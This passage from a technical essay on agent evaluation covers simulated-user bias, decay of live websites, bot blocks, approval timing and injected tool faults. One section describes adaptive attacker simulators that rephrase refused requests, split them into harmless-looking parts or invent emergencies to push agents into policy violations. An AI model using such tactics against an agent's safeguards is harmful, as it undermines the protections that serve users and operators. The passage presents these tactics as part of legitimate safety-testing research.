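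Five episodes are not enough to establish how hard a task is. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time, and the task then counts as never solved. Because of regression to the mean, a later test of such a task is likely to show a higher rate, even with the same simulator. The researchers don't report an unchanged rerun, which would measure this effect directly, but we can estimate it.

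Suppose the tasks' true success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.85 and 0.55. This curve matches GPT-4o's results in the original τ-bench experiments (61% for one attempt and about 25% for eight out of eight). For a task with c successes in five episodes, the expected success rate on a rerun is

(c + 0.85) / (5 + 0.85 + 0.55)

| Simulated successes | Rate used in the study | Expected rate on a rerun |
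|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 13% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 45% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 91% |

On this estimate, regression to the mean accounts for about 13 of the 31 points on the hardest tasks. It doesn't explain the gap on the moderate tasks, because their expected rate stays at 60%. But there are only three moderate tasks, and their true average could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The 39% rate with people is about two standard deviations below 60%, and this gap was one of the two largest out of six.

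Under the same assumptions, the miscalibration score would be about 10 points even if people and simulated users were interchangeable. The reported score of 15.1 is higher, so there may well be a real difference, but it is much smaller than the score suggests.

When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty level. They took this as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But under the beta curve, rerunning the simulator with the original prompt would also move about 11 tasks. Sorting the tasks using one set of episodes and measuring the simulated success rate with a fresh set fixes this problem.

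Their comparison between groups of people avoids the sorting problem. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White participants who mainly spoke Standard American English and in 39.4% of those with Black participants who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English. An evaluator can't find such a gap by running more episodes with a single simulated customer.

### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

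*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of simulated users with people. In the study, 451 people played the customer across all 165 retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, with three conversations per task, and 31 simulators were tested on the same tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

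The 14-point gap is based on the highest of 31 results, and the highest result is usually somewhat inflated by luck. The fact that most of the general-purpose simulators gave a success rate above 63.6% is more informative. All four models specially trained to imitate users gave lower rates, which the researchers attribute to difficulty following the instructions.

Zhou and colleagues also measured miscalibration, but they sorted tasks by the agent's average success across all simulators, which is much less noisy than sorting by five episodes. When they compared groups of people with each other, they found a miscalibration of 8.1 points. GPT-4o had the lowest miscalibration of the main simulators, at 9.6 points, so on this measure it was barely worse than a second group of people.

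Its conversations were much less lifelike:

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for identification, a human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, gave these details in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The human conversation took eight turns and the simulated one took three. When an agent made a mistake in another task, the participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised.

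Zhou and colleagues argue that this cooperation creates an "easy mode" that inflates success rates. They show that cooperation and higher success rates occur together, but not that one causes the other. Human error may explain more of the gap between success rates with simulators and with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% with simulators. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a similar pattern on τ²-bench, where an agent's success rate with people rose from 61% to 75% when failures caused by the user or the test environment were excluded.

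The gap could be larger in real service. Zhou and colleagues' participants were role-playing, and the researchers used a language model to discard conversations in which participants did it badly. This presumably also removed some of the confused or careless behavior that real customers show.

The human conversations also exposed a problem with the final database check. Participants judged 70.6% of the episodes that scored 0 to be successful, and a third of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Neither the check nor the participants' judgment is enough to assess safety. For example, a customer may be happy with a refund that the shop's policy forbids, so user satisfaction can hide a policy violation.

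### Scoring the user separately from the agent

A simulated user can make a serious mistake in an episode that the agent passes, so Jain and Sandhu score the user separately from the agent. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turns the user's private instructions into four to eight yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the customer waited for the agent to ask for her phone number. GPT-5.6 Sol reviews the criteria, and Claude then applies them to each conversation without being told which simulator produced it. The *User Fidelity Score* is the share of episodes in which the user meets every criterion, whether or not the agent succeeds.

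A test of seven user simulators on 375 tasks used GPT-5.5 as the agent. In 24.4% of the episodes that the agent passed, the simulated user had broken at least one of its instructions. By far the most common failure was giving information too early. One simulated customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002", although its instructions were to wait for the agent's questions.

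Early disclosure occurred 480 times but lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 points on average. In more than half of the comparisons, the rate was higher with early disclosure. Departures from the user's goal, such as stopping early, occurred 134 times and lowered the rate by 52 points.

The difference comes from the final check of the phone's state. The phone usually ends in the wrong state if John abandons his goal, but the agent can still reach the correct state, with less work, if he volunteers his number. In successful episodes with early disclosure, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average and asked slightly fewer questions. This also casts doubt on whether early disclosure caused the inflated success rates that Zhou and colleagues found.

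Safety measurements are more sensitive to how the simulated user behaves. Suppose a simulated Mei writes "Yes, I confirm, go ahead" in her first message. The agent can no longer issue the return without her confirmation, so the episode counts as safe whether or not the agent would have asked for it. If this happens often, the measured violation rate will be too low.

The fidelity score misses some errors too. In telephone support, Jain and Sandhu could check the user's actions directly in the tool log. They found 54 conversations in which the user skipped a required action, and 23 of these still passed every criterion. Claude also wrote the criteria and applied them, and only one author checked a sample of its work.

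They found that the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulators, a gap of 15.2 points. They ran only one episode per task and simulator, so they couldn't measure chance directly. But given the number of tasks, each average has a standard error of at most 2.2 points, and seven equivalent simulators would rarely differ by more than 9. The simulator therefore did affect the score. Without GPT-5.4-mini, though, the gap falls to 7.6 points, which chance could conceivably explain.

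### Why more episodes don't remove bias

If b is the simulator's bias, s is the run-to-run standard deviation and n is the number of independent runs, the typical error of the average score is

√(b² + s²/n)

If a simulator makes the success rate 5 points higher than it would be with people, and the run-to-run standard deviation is 3 points, the typical error is 5.8 points after one run, 5.1 after ten and 5.0 after a thousand. More runs narrow the confidence interval but don't correct the simulator's bias. After ten runs, the interval extends only about 2 points either side of the average and will usually exclude the true rate with people. A narrow interval shows only that the result is repeatable with that simulator.

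### Choosing a simulated user

The simplest option is to pin one user model, with a fixed version and prompt. This suits comparisons between agents, or between versions of the same agent, because the simulator's bias affects both scores and largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel completely, because some agents may suit a particular simulator better than others. A downloadable model is safer to pin than a hosted one, which its provider may withdraw. Seshadri and colleagues could not use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, because it had been retired.

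Rotating several user models gives a better estimate of an agent's absolute success rate than using one. In Seshadri and colleagues' data, the agent's true average success rate appears to vary across user models with a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. If an evaluator wants the average over user models of this kind, twelve runs with one model give a typical error of 3.8 points, while three runs with each of four models give 2.0. Rotation doesn't remove faults that the models share, such as excessive politeness, and it helps less on a benchmark like AppWorld-UL, where the user model matters little.

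Scripted replies remove the user's randomness, which is useful for testing one moment in an episode. An evaluator can have Mei say "do whatever is cheapest" and count how often the agent issues the return without asking. Scripts work best for short exchanges because they fail once the agent asks something the writer didn't foresee, as probably happened to Yang and colleagues.

Evaluators can audit the simulated user's errors with any of these choices. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, compares candidate simulators by the share of episodes with any user error and the share with errors that change the result. Safety evaluators should also count errors that don't change the result, because early consent is one of them. Evaluators must not decide whether to exclude an episode based on how the agent performed in it.

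Only a comparison with people can show how large the bias is. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases, then checking whether the ranking of agents stays the same. Even with fewer tasks, an evaluator needs roughly 350 conversations with people, or about 60 hours of participants' time, and as many with the simulator to detect a 10-point difference from a success rate around 65%. Distinguishing a 2% violation rate from a 4% rate takes more than 1,100 of each.

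Zhou and colleagues told a simulator based on GPT-5-mini to act more like a person by revealing information gradually, pushing back and showing frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its miscalibration rose from 18 to 29 points.

A pinned simulator with an audit is a reasonable default for most safety tests. To claim that the agent is safe with real customers, the developer needs to include some real customers in the evidence.

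### When the simulated user is an attacker

Some safety tests, such as BLINDSPOT, use a simulated user that attacks the agent and adapts to its replies. If the agent refuses a request, the attacker can rephrase it, split it into harmless-looking parts or invent an emergency. The attacker's skill at finding weaknesses matters much more in these tests than its resemblance to ordinary customers.

When the simulated user is an attacker, the violation rate depends on both the agent and the attacker. If each new approach has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who gets one approach per episode will produce a violation rate of 2%, and one who gets ten will produce a rate of about 18%. A low rate may also mean that the attacker was weak, or that the model playing it refused to attack, which an audit should catch. The result is meaningful only when reported with the attacker's model,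 instructions, number of turns and number of attempts.

Using a fixed attack makes agents easier to compare but can make an agent look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues tuned their noise instructions against a reference agent, giving o3 as an example, and then froze them. Yet user noise only reduced o3's success on τ²-bench from 70% to 68%. A frozen attack may miss weaknesses that an attacker responding to the agent would find. Replaying successful attacks on another agent has the same drawback.

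Averaging over several attackers can also mislead, although an average over different simulators of ordinary users is a sensible estimate of typical performance. If four attackers achieve violation rates of 0%, 0%, 0% and 20%, the average is 5%, but a real attacker would use the method that works 20% of the time. The evaluator should report the strongest attacker's rate and confirm it with fresh episodes, since the highest of several noisy rates tends to be too high.

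An attacker that remembers earlier episodes can improve as the test goes on, so the episodes are not independent and the usual standard error will be too small. The evaluator can avoid this by clearing the attacker's memory after every episode. If learning is part of the threat, the evaluator instead has to repeat the whole series of attacks from the beginning and count each series as one observation.

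## Live websites and state that changes with time

Evaluators can fix a simulated customer's model and prompt, but they can't fix the contents of a live website, because the company that runs it can change the pages at any time. An agent that shops, books or searches on the real web therefore faces a slightly different environment from one episode to the next, and a very different one after a year or two.

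### Two visits to the same page

Suppose Mei's shop is a real website and an agent searches it twice for the cheapest office chair. Between visits, one chair may sell out and another go on sale, so the right answer changes. The page may also look different, since many sites test new layouts on a random group of visitors. Personalisation can reorder the search results based on earlier clicks. The visitor's apparent location can change the currency, language or range of products. The site may also flag the visitor as a possible bot and show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) or block access.

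Even an archived copy of a page can behave differently when a browser loads it again. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists the current time, random values and the available computing resources among the reasons. Changes to the browser can also affect how a page runs. Before 2015, Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, loaded insecure scripts on secure pages. Later versions don't, so a page archived in 2010 may run differently today.

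Most of these differences can be fluctuation or drift, depending on how long they last:

| What differs | As fluctuation | As drift |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Stories and adverts rotate | A page disappears or moves |
| Layout | Visitors fall into different test groups | The site adopts a new design for everyone |
| Personalisation | Recent clicks reorder the results | The site replaces its ranking system |
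| Stock and prices | An item sells out for a day | The shop drops the product |
| Bot checks | A CAPTCHA appears on some visits | The site starts to block nearly all automated visits |

Running more episodes averages out the fluctuation only if the evaluator spreads them over time. Ten episodes in one hour probably share the same prices and stock, so getting similar results from them is little evidence of how the agent will do tomorrow. The site can also put the agent in a new layout group in every episode if each one starts with a fresh browser profile. If the evaluator reuses one profile, the agent will usually stay in one group, and repeating the test won't show what happens in the other.

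A difference in location is usually a difference in setup. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested a GPT-3.5 agent on 104 live tasks, running it from three countries. It succeeded on 16.5% of the tasks from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.7% from the United Kingdom. The American and Singaporean rates could easily differ by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the British rate, which amounts to 9 solved tasks against 22 from Singapore, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. The agent also completed only 23.6% of the intermediate steps from the United Kingdom, compared with 40.2% from the United States.

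### How quickly web tasks expire

In *WebCanvas*, Pan and colleagues sampled 780 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection that stores websites as saved pages, and tried them on the live sites about a year after Mind2Web's release. Of these tasks, 96 (12%) no longer worked. This probably underestimates decay, because they had first excluded every task that mentioned a specific date or time. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 12% figure.

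They discarded another 142 tasks as ambiguous or hard to grade, and followed the remaining 542 for three months. Seven expired, and the recorded route to the solution changed for another 11. Seven expiries in three months is about 5% a year, although with so few cases anything from 2% to 10% is plausible. If changed routes count as well, the rate is about 13% a year.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks roughly two years after the benchmark's release and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference trajectory. That figure should be compared with about 23%, the share of tasks that would have expired after two years at a steady 12% a year. Xue and colleagues also counted tasks that an agent could still complete by a new route, and they don't report excluding time-sensitive ones. In the three-month follow-up to WebCanvas,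 counting changed routes raised the total from 7 to 18, so the broader definition could explain most of the difference between 23% and 47%.

Which rate matters depends on the grader. Expired tasks lower any agent's score, while a changed route lowers it only if the grader compares the agent's actions with the recorded ones. Expiry alone can lower scores enough to distort comparisons. An agent that solves 60% of live tasks would lose nearly 4 percentage points in six months if 12% of tasks expired each year, and about 1.5 points if 5% did.

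Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and promise to replace any task that expires with one of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years may cover partly different tasks, so a report needs to give the benchmark version and the dates of testing.

The most recent figures are for WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) removed 48 tasks that earlier researchers had classed as impossible, 43 on a site that blocked their network, and 16 with outdated wording. They also moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years. One of their agents scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the remaining 536 tasks, because it solved only 17 of the 107 removed tasks. A reader who didn't know about the removals could mistake the 9-point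 difference for an improvement in the agent.

Changes to a live website can also make the grader wrong. Pan and colleagues check whether the agent reached certain web addresses, because addresses are less likely than buttons to change when a site's layout does. But if a site renames its addresses, a correct episode fails the check. Xue and colleagues instead have a language model grade the episode from the task, the agent's actions and selected screenshots. This method should be less affected by redesigns, but it introduces more grading error, since the model agrees with human graders only about 85% of the time.

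All this evidence is about task success. Pan and colleagues avoided tasks that required a login or an irreversible action, which are the tasks where an agent could do the most harm, so tasks that involve checkout pages or account settings may expire at a different rate. An expired task can also raise or lower the violation rate. An agent that can't find the "cancel subscription" button may give up, which breaks no rule, or it may look for another way to cancel and exceed its authority.

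### Sites that block the agent

Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran WebVoyager's full task set twice. The agent's final answer reported a bot check in 93% of the 86 episodes on the Cambridge Dictionary site, and in at most 2.4% of episodes on each of the other 14 sites. A block like this persists and affects nearly every visit, so repeating the test from the same network won't help.

Other blocks are intermittent. In two runs of Online-Mind2Web, the medicines site drugs.com blocked 9 of 16 episodes and Google Shopping blocked all 8. Nine sites, which together account for 20 tasks, blocked at least half of their episodes. Xue and colleagues had excluded sites with strong bot protection when they built the benchmark a year and a half earlier. Some sites may have tightened their checks since then, or they may block traffic from the later team's network.

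Pham-Dinh and colleagues noticed that bot checks became more frequent as they sent more requests from one address, so they ran only one episode at a time on each Online-Mind2Web site and waited two minutes between episodes. An evaluator who runs many episodes in parallel to reduce noise may trigger more blocks and lower the average score.

Sites were removed based on blocks, regardless of whether the agent had solved the tasks. This avoids favouring the agent, but a block is detected only if the agent's final answer reveals it. If the agent met a bot check and then invented an answer, the block would be missed.

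An agent can look safer than it is when a website blocks some of its episodes. If an agent breaks a payment rule in 6% of the episodes in which it reaches the checkout, and the site blocks a third of all episodes before that point, the measured violation rate across all episodes is 4%. A stricter bot check would lower the measured rate further.

### Three sites in six versions

On the live web, an evaluator can't separate the effect of a redesign from changes in content, stock and blocking. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) isolated the effect of design by building three websites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop) in six versions each. The versions imitate designs from different periods, from bare early pages to a modern shop with pop-up adverts. The articles, products and goals stay the same, so a change in the score must come from the interface or from chance. The benchmark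 has 231 goals, or 1,386 tasks across the six versions.

Small open models attempted each test task three times. Some read the page as code or as an accessibility tree, a structured text list of the page's contents. Others saw screenshots with labels on the clickable parts.

| Model and input | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, page code | 17.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page code | 20.4% | 27.8% |
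| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshots | 2.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemma-3 12B, page code | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B, labelled screenshots | 7.4% | 14.8% |

Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents that rely on screenshots are more vulnerable to redesigns. The result for Qwen-3 VL 8B is striking, and its "thinking" version shows a similar pattern, but Gemma's scores varied by about 7 points with either input. The smaller gaps may also be largely chance. Each figure comes from 103 test goals and three runs, so six equally difficult versions could differ by about 6 points between best and worst. The 19-point gap is far too large to be explained by chance.

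Training on a single version made a model more sensitive to changes in design. The table gives the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, reading the accessibility tree, after training on successful trajectories from different versions:

| Training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
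| Version 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

After training on version 1, the agent's success fell steadily from version 1 to version 5 as the design became more modern. Ishmam and Marino say the loss often grows with the distance between versions. These results fit that claim well, but Llama-3.1 8B, trained the same way, did almost as well on version 4 (17.8%) as on version 1 (18.1%). When trained on five versions, the agent did well on the sixth, which it had never seen.

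Evaluators usually check for drift by retesting an old, unchanged agent, but the size of the drop depends on the agent. By these numbers, if a site moved from version 1 to version 5, the untrained agent would lose 3 points and the agent trained on version 1 would lose 13. Retesting either agent would show that something had changed, but an evaluator couldn't use one agent's loss to correct the other's score.

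The six designs span decades, so they differ from one another much more than a website typically changes in a year. The models are also small, and even the best solved fewer than 40% of the tasks overall. Leading models may perform much better on an unfamiliar page.

### One control at a time

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) makes much smaller changes. It has six imitation websites in Russian, for shopping, books, groceries, train tickets, hotels and documents. An agent might be told to get a train ticket for 4 October. In one version of the website it picks the date from a pop-up calendar, and in another it types the date into a field. The instruction and the conditions for success stay the same.

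There are 65 original tasks and 87 variants derived from 25 of them. Of the variants, 70 change one control, 12 only switch to a dark colour theme, and 5 change three controls that share a screen. The sites record meaningful actions, such as choosing a fare or paying, and a program checks this record against the task's conditions, so no language model has to judge the result.

For a given control and agent, the proposed measure of sensitivity is

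Δ = success rate on the original tasks − success rate on their variants

Emelyanov and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and scaffold, once each. They haven't yet reported Δ, only success rates that pool originals and variants. The best combination, Gemini 3.8 Flash in the OpenManus scaffold, completed 82.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna ranged from 59.2% to 79.6% across five scaffolds, which shows how much the scaffold can matter. The pooled rates don't show whether replacing a calendar with a text field affects success. Evaluators will need repeated runs to find out, because a single run on 25 original tasks can have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

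### Realism against reproducibility

WebForge describes the choice of website as a conflict between realism, repeatability and low manual effort. Live sites are realistic but change over time. Controlled copies are repeatable but usually lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and delays of the real web. Both take a lot of manual work. Yuan and colleagues argue that the clean copies make agents look more robust than they are.

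One benchmark uses websites built by language-model agents. One agent plans a task, a second builds the site, a third adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays, and a fourth works through the solution in a real browser to confirm that the task can be solved. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, at 75.9%.

That figure doesn't show how much the added disturbances hurt the agent's performance, because it combines their effect with the task's other difficulties. Realism also depends on both how often a disturbance happens and whether it varies between episodes. A cookie notice that appears in every episode tests whether the agent can close it. If a live site shows the notice to only half its visitors, the agent's trajectories can diverge at that point, and this divergence won't occur on a site that always shows the notice.

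### Dates, sessions and events that don't wait

Some tasks change meaning even when the website stays the same. "Book a table for next Friday" refers to a different day each week. A task with a fixed date becomes impossible once the date passes, because booking forms don't accept past dates. Pan and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a flight to Hawaii next month if the weather is good, for which a fixed answer key can't work.

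Before each episode, WebPageBench automatically moves all the dates in a task forward by the same number of days, so that the earliest is today or later, and rewrites the instruction to match. Pham-Dinh and colleagues' three-year shift keeps the day and month but changes the weekday. Both methods keep the task possible but can change its difficulty. For example, a hotel stay moved from Friday 15 December 2023 to Tuesday 15 December 2026 may have different prices and more free rooms.

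Login sessions and authorisations also expire. An agent that pauses too long may end up back at the login page with an empty form. If a stored password is available, the agent must then decide whether it is allowed to use it, a decision it would not face in a faster episode.

In many simulated environments, nothing happens while the model is thinking, but in *Gaia2* time flows continuously, and events can change its simulated apps, such as email and shopping, while the agent works. It has 800 scenarios and runs on a platform described in *ARE* (2025). According to *Gaia2* (2026), the simulated clock pauses while the model produces a response and then moves forward by a matching interval, so thinking uses up simulated time but an outage at the model's provider need not. The researchers ran each scenario three times to allow for variation.

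*SCLATE* (2026), which presents another platform for running agents, describes some Gaia2 scenarios in detail. In one, the agent invites four people to a film night and tells the user which day it has chosen. The four replies arrive 107, 159, 189 and 200 seconds after that message. The agent finished its turn early, so the platform skipped 102 seconds of waiting and delivered the first reply. An agent still working after two minutes would have received that reply before it finished.

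Model-side and environment-side randomness are harder to separate when the environment changes while the model reasons. Suppose the model reasons for longer in one episode but then takes the same action. On a frozen website, the extra reasoning changes only the context. In Gaia2, it can also change which messages have arrived and in what order.

In another scenario, an agent has filled a shopping cart and planned a party when a friend replies that she wants only items under $13 and a Saturday date. The agent must remove three items and move the party before it pays. Only 3 of 15 combinations of scaffold and model passed. Timing alone can't explain the failures, because the scenario also requires a long series of correct actions and includes a distracting email. To measure the effect of timing, an evaluator would run the same scenario with the same model at several simulated speeds.

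### An approval that expires before the payment

For example, an agent might buy equipment for a company. At step 5, a manager approves a $1,800 laptop, and the approval is valid for 15 minutes. The agent compares suppliers, checks the delivery address and pays at step 20. The company forbids payment without a valid approval, but the agent never checks the expiry time.

Suppose each step takes 50 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and step times are independent. The 15 steps between approval and payment then take 750 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of √15 × 30, or about 116 seconds. If the total roughly follows a normal distribution, it exceeds the 900-second limit in about 10% of episodes.

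| Average time per step | Steps from approval to payment | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 15 | 0.5% |
| 50 seconds | 15 | 10% |
| 60 seconds | 15 | 50% |
| 50 seconds | 18 | 50% |

When an approval has a time limit, a slightly slower server or three extra look-ups can delay a permitted purchase until it becomes a violation, even though the agent treats the approval the same way in every episode. If the test environment's clock doesn't advance while the agent works, the measured violation rate is zero.

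The final database may look the same in both cases, with one approval and one laptop. To detect the violation, the grader needs the times of the approval and the payment. Even WebPageBench's detailed event record isn't enough, because its grader checks that certain events occurred with the right values but ignores their order. If the payment system rejects expired approvals, the evaluator also has to decide whether a failed payment attempt counts as a violation.

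A more direct test is to make the approval expire before step 20 in every episode and measure how often the agent checks it and asks for a new one. The ordinary violation rate also depends on how often slow episodes occur in deployment, so estimating it requires realistic timings as well.

### Leftovers from earlier episodes

State left over from one episode can also affect the next. If an agent leaves a chair in the shopping cart, the next agent sent to buy a chair may buy two. An old approval in the inbox is more dangerous, because the next agent may treat it as permission for its own purchase. A violation like this depends on the order of the tasks, so it may disappear when the evaluator reruns the episode alone.

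Local websites make it easy to keep one episode's changes from affecting the next. In Pham-Dinh and colleagues' own benchmark of 65 imitation sites, every browser session starts from the same data and writes its changes to a separate layer. WebPageBench gives each episode its own state and event record. On a live site, the evaluator can open a fresh browser but can't erase a test account's order history or clear the site's record of a suspicious network address.

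The agent's memory can also carry information between episodes. In WebPageBench's results, the Ouroboros scaffold with GPT-5.6 Luna completed 121 of 152 tasks when each episode started with a fresh memory and 106 when all episodes shared one. The difference is about two standard errors and comes from one run of each setup, so it is only suggestive. But evaluators who allow a shared memory can't treat the episodes as independent, and should keep the task order fixed or vary it deliberately.

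### Signs that a score moved because the web moved

Breaking down results by site is often the quickest way to check for problems such as a blocked site. Cambridge Dictionary accounted for 43 of the 595 WebVoyager tasks that remained after the impossible ones were removed. If an agent normally solved 69% of those 43, a complete block would lower its overall score by 5 points, which could be mistaken for a slight decline in the agent's ability. The breakdown would show successes falling from about 30 to none on that site, with no change on the other 14.

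Failures may also start on a particular day. If an agent's success on a hotel site drops on 3 March and stays low, a redesign or a new bot check is a likely cause, whereas ordinary fluctuation would scatter the failures over the month. Tasks with fixed dates tend to fail from the day the date passes. (Failures that return at the same hour each day are more likely to come from server load.)

The next check is whether the reference answers still hold. Pan and colleagues replay the recorded human route for each task and have a person inspect any that break, which takes about half as much human work per task as the original annotation. Some successes are worth checking too, because an agent that answers from its training data may match an outdated answer key.

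An evaluator who retests an unchanged agent can better tell why its score changed by also running it on a fixed local copy of the sites. If the score falls only on the live sites, those sites have probably changed. If both scores fall, the cause is more likely to be the hosted model, the scaffold or the machines.

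## Tool failures and computing limits

A fixed local copy of a website keeps its pages from changing, but an agent's tool calls can still fail, and its machine can run out of memory or time. If a call fails in one episode and succeeds in the next, the two trajectories can diverge from that point.

### What the agent sees and whether a retry helps

Suppose Mei's agent asks a tool for the status of her order. The tool might return an error message, answer very late, return an incomplete or outdated record, or return a complete record that is wrong. Calling it again helps in some cases and not in others:

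| What the agent sees | A retry can succeed | A retry fails too |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The server was busy for a few seconds | The shop has suspended the agent's account |
| Delay | One request got stuck in a queue | The tool hangs on every call |
| Partial or stale result | The connection broke halfway through the reply | The tool reads from a copy that updates once a day |
| Plausible wrong result | A rare mix-up returned another customer's order | A bug reports every order as delivered |

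*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) makes the same distinction between faults that a retry can fix and faults that it can't. Timeouts, dropped connections and temporary request limits belong to the first group, and a suspended account belongs to the second. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults by how long they last. A transient fault affects one call, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a permanent fault affects every call until somebody fixes it.

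An agent that sees an error can retry, switch to another tool, or tell the user that the tool is down. Retrying can help when a server is busy but not when an account is suspended, and the error message doesn't always reveal the cause. An agent that receives a wrong but plausible record has no reason to do any of these things. If the tool reports an undelivered order as delivered, the agent may issue a return that the shop's policy forbids, because the record makes the return look allowed. A grader that checks the real order would count this as a violation, but one that reads only the trajectory would not, so the evaluator should decide before the test whether such cases count as violations.

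### Longer episodes meet more faults

If each call fails independently with probability f, the chance that an episode of n calls meets at least one fault is 1 − (1 − f)^n, the same formula as for an agent that leaves a workable path and can't return:

| Calls in the episode | f = 0.5% | f = 2% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% | 99% |

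If each tool call has a 2% chance of a fault, about 18% of 10-call episodes will include at least one, compared with 64% of 50-call episodes. An evaluator who tests an agent only on short tasks will therefore see little of how it handles faults, even if the tools are as reliable as in deployment.

Real faults often come in clusters, which changes these numbers. Suppose 2% of calls fail because the server is down for a few hours every week or two. Then only slightly more than 2% of episodes encounter a fault, but nearly every call in those episodes fails. A 50-call episode contains one failed call on average whether faults are clustered or independent, so an evaluator can't use the fault rate per call to distinguish the two cases. An outage during a test also affects every episode running at the time, so those episodes are not independent.

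### Fifteen models and short-lived faults

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times.

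To measure how often repeated attempts had the same outcome, they took the success rate p̂ for each task and averaged over the T tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) · Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. This scale is strict, so an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would score only about 0.71. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

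The temperature was 0 wherever the model allowed it, but the reasoning models kept their default sampling settings. The GAIA agents also browsed the web, where pages and search results can change between attempts. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to numerical effects in the serving system, but that explanation is too narrow because it leaves out these other sources.

*Fault robustness* is the success rate with injected faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and only a little lower on GAIA. Renaming data fields and changing date formats also did little harm. The effect of rewording the instructions varied much more, and several models dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with real technical failures but not with rephrased instructions.

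The way they injected faults may explain part of this. They set a fault probability of 20% per call, but in their published pseudocode the fault injector also retries the call up to three times. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the agent saw a fault on about 2.1% of calls. An episode with ten calls would then have an 89% chance of at least one injected fault, but the agent would see a fault in only 19% of such episodes, whereas a reworded instruction affects every episode.

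The faults that do reach the agent are also fairly easy to handle. About 90% are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, and the agent's next call has a 98% chance of working. None of the faults produces a plausible but wrong result. AgentNoiseBench did include misleading results in its tool noise, which usually did more damage than user noise.

The near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence that agents can finish their tasks despite an occasional, visible and short-lived fault. They do not measure whether the agents stay safe, because an agent that skips an identity check when the look-up keeps timing out still counts as robust to faults if it then makes the correct booking.

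### Tools that stay broken

Iannillo and colleagues obtained a very different result with agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Their program sits between the agent and its tools and can replace, delay or alter what the tools return.

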